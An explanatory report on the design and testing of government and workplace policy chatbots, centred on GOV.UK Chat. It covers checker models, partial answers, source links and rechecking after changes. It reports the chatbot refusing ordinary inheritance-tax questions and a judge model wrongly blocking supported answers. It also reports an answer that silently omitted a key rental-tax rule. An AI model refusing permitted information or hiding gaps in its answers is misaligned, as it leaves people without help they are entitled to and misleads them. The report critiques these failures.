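In GOV.UK Chat, a second language model checks each response for advice, tone and quality, and the user sees the response only if it passes. Which?, a UK consumer organisation, asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax and received replies such as "I cannot give advice". On the third attempt, the chatbot said that its response did not meet its content guidelines, and rewording the question did not help. Refusing to recommend a course of action is reasonable, but guidance can explain the general rules on inheritance tax without advising anyone.

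Blocking an answer whenever a checker rejects one of its claims can withhold many supported answers. The example judge in the section on language models wrongly rejected 10 percent of supported claims. If its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 34 percent of answers that contain four claims, all supported (1 − 0.9⁴). The errors may not be independent in practice, so an employer should measure how many supported answers it would block, as well as how many supported claims the judge rejects.

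Rewriting avoids some of these losses but adds at least two steps, writing the new answer and checking it. GOV.UK Chat already takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. GDS is considering showing the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest. The safety checks would have to change, because a user might read a sentence before a check rejects it. A different checker or a person should assess the rewritten answers, for the reasons given earlier.

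A partial answer is often the best response when the documents cover only part of the question, and GOV.UK Chat gives partial answers in such cases. But the chatbot has to make clear what it has left out. Which? received a mostly good answer about tax on rental income that included the £1,000 tax-free allowance. The answer omitted the rule that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and it didn't indicate that anything was missing.

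GDS added clarifying questions after the web pilot, when the chatbot had failed to answer some ambiguous questions. Clarifying questions are also useful when the user leaves out a fact, as in the childcare question. A chatbot should ask only when the reply could change the answer. Someone who asks about leave for an aunt does not need to give their length of service, because the policy provides no paid leave for an aunt, however long the person has worked there.

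Some questions need to be answered by a person. During the pilots, some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. GOV.UK Chat doesn't offer this, although GDS plans to let users move to departmental support within the same interface. Until then, they can call the government's helplines, which receive more than 100,000 calls a day. One purpose of the chatbot is to reduce those calls, so it shouldn't hand over too many questions. The best questions to hand over are those where a mistake would have serious consequences and the policy leaves room for judgement.

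### Whether users check the sources

GOV.UK Chat links to the pages it used for each answer, and tells new users to check answers against them. GDS has found it hard to get this message across. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes later research in which some users thought answers could be wrong only if they had asked badly, some thought answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would notice any mistakes. After GDS improved its warnings, just under 80 percent of research participants understood that the chatbot could be inaccurate.

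People who understand the risk may still not act on it. GDS saw some participants open the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, but its published results don't include how often users do this or how many errors they catch. A survey for the comparison site Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), found that 18 percent of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. The survey is weak evidence about policy chatbots because it covered all kinds of advice and didn't measure whether people opened a source.

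Some errors are obvious only to someone who opens the source page. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) describes a Google AI summary that gave the cost of setting up a charity as £13 online or £40 by post. The UK's business department contrasts this with the fees for incorporating a company, which have been £100 and £124 since February 2026. The lower figures look just as plausible, so a user has no reason to doubt them.

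People can also miss errors while looking at the source. Participants in the study by Chu and colleagues were asked to find contradictions, but they missed most of them when answers cited whole documents. An ordinary user in a hurry would probably miss more.

Quoting the relevant passage beside the answer saves the user from searching a long page. But a quotation can create false confidence if an exception appears elsewhere in the policy, as it does in section 7 of the leave policy. The display should therefore include any definition or exception that affects the answer, and link to the full policy. Links and quotations don't help much when the search missed the right document, because the chatbot shows only the pages it used.

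An employer can record how often employees open the links, and can ask volunteers to use a test version that contains some wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that the volunteers notice would show how much protection the links provide.

### Who is responsible for checking

To use GOV.UK Chat, people must accept terms that make them "responsible for checking the accuracy" of its answers (*GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). Which? explains that taxpayers who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice in limited circumstances, and one condition is that it was reasonable to rely on the advice. The repeated instructions to check answers make it harder to argue that this condition was met.

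In the Air Canada case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal did not expect customers to double-check the chatbot's answer, partly because the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. GOV.UK Chat does explain this, by telling users that AI makes mistakes and that the linked pages are its sources. A Canadian small-claims decision does not bind UK courts, and it is unclear whether a similar warning would have protected Air Canada.

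Whatever the legal position, the tribunal's view is the better basis for designing a chatbot. People use one because they don't want to read the policy, and a warning does not change that. When deciding whether the chatbot's error rate is acceptable, an employer should assume that most employees will rely on its answers.

### Rechecking after a change

Test results apply only to the policy, search system and model that produced them. A change to any one of these can introduce errors, and each requires different checks:

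| What changed | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| The policy | The search index, the answer key, any examples in the prompts, and questions affected by the new wording |
| The search system | Whether it finds every section needed for each test question, and whether the chatbot still declines when the answer is missing |
| The model that writes answers | The full set of test questions, including refusals, citations and output format |
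| The checker | Its false approval and false rejection rates on claims that experts have labelled |

When someone publishes or updates a GOV.UK page, the publishing system automatically sends the new text to GOV.UK Chat's search index. Updating the index doesn't correct outdated information elsewhere. Suppose section 7 of the leave policy changes from 1 day to 3. Correct answers will be marked wrong if the answer key still gives 1 day, and an old example in the prompt could lead the model to keep answering 1 day. The employer should search for every place that repeats the old rule, including other policies.

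A change to the search system can lower accuracy without affecting groundedness, for example if a new method of splitting documents causes the search to miss section 7. The employer should therefore test the search separately by checking whether it returns the sections listed in the answer key.

A new model can be better on average and still get some questions wrong that the old one answered correctly. Earlier versions of GOV.UK Chat used OpenAI's models, according to *Electronic Government*, another parliamentary answer (Lloyd, 2025), and newer versions use Anthropic's. When testing a change of model, it helps to keep everything else fixed. *Application*, the documentation for the chatbot's software, refers to a "frozen" search index that developers can use for testing. With a fixed index, a change in the answers cannot come from an update to the guidance.

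GDS requires each revision to improve at least one of its six criteria without making any of the others worse. Average scores alone can't show whether the answers to individual questions got worse. Suppose a new model corrects 20 of the old model's errors on 400 test questions but gets 15 questions wrong that the old model got right. Accuracy still rises by 1.25 percentage points. The employer should read all 15 wrong answers before switching, since one of them could be to the question about the grandmother.

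An employer that discovers an error after launch may also need to correct answers its chatbot has already given. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so it can search for other answers affected by the same fault. But Which? reports that GDS stores them separately from users' login identities, which protects privacy and probably makes it harder to contact the people who received a wrong answer. A workplace chatbot could let employees choose to receive corrections, so that someone wrongly told to expect 5 days' leave hears about the mistake before taking it.
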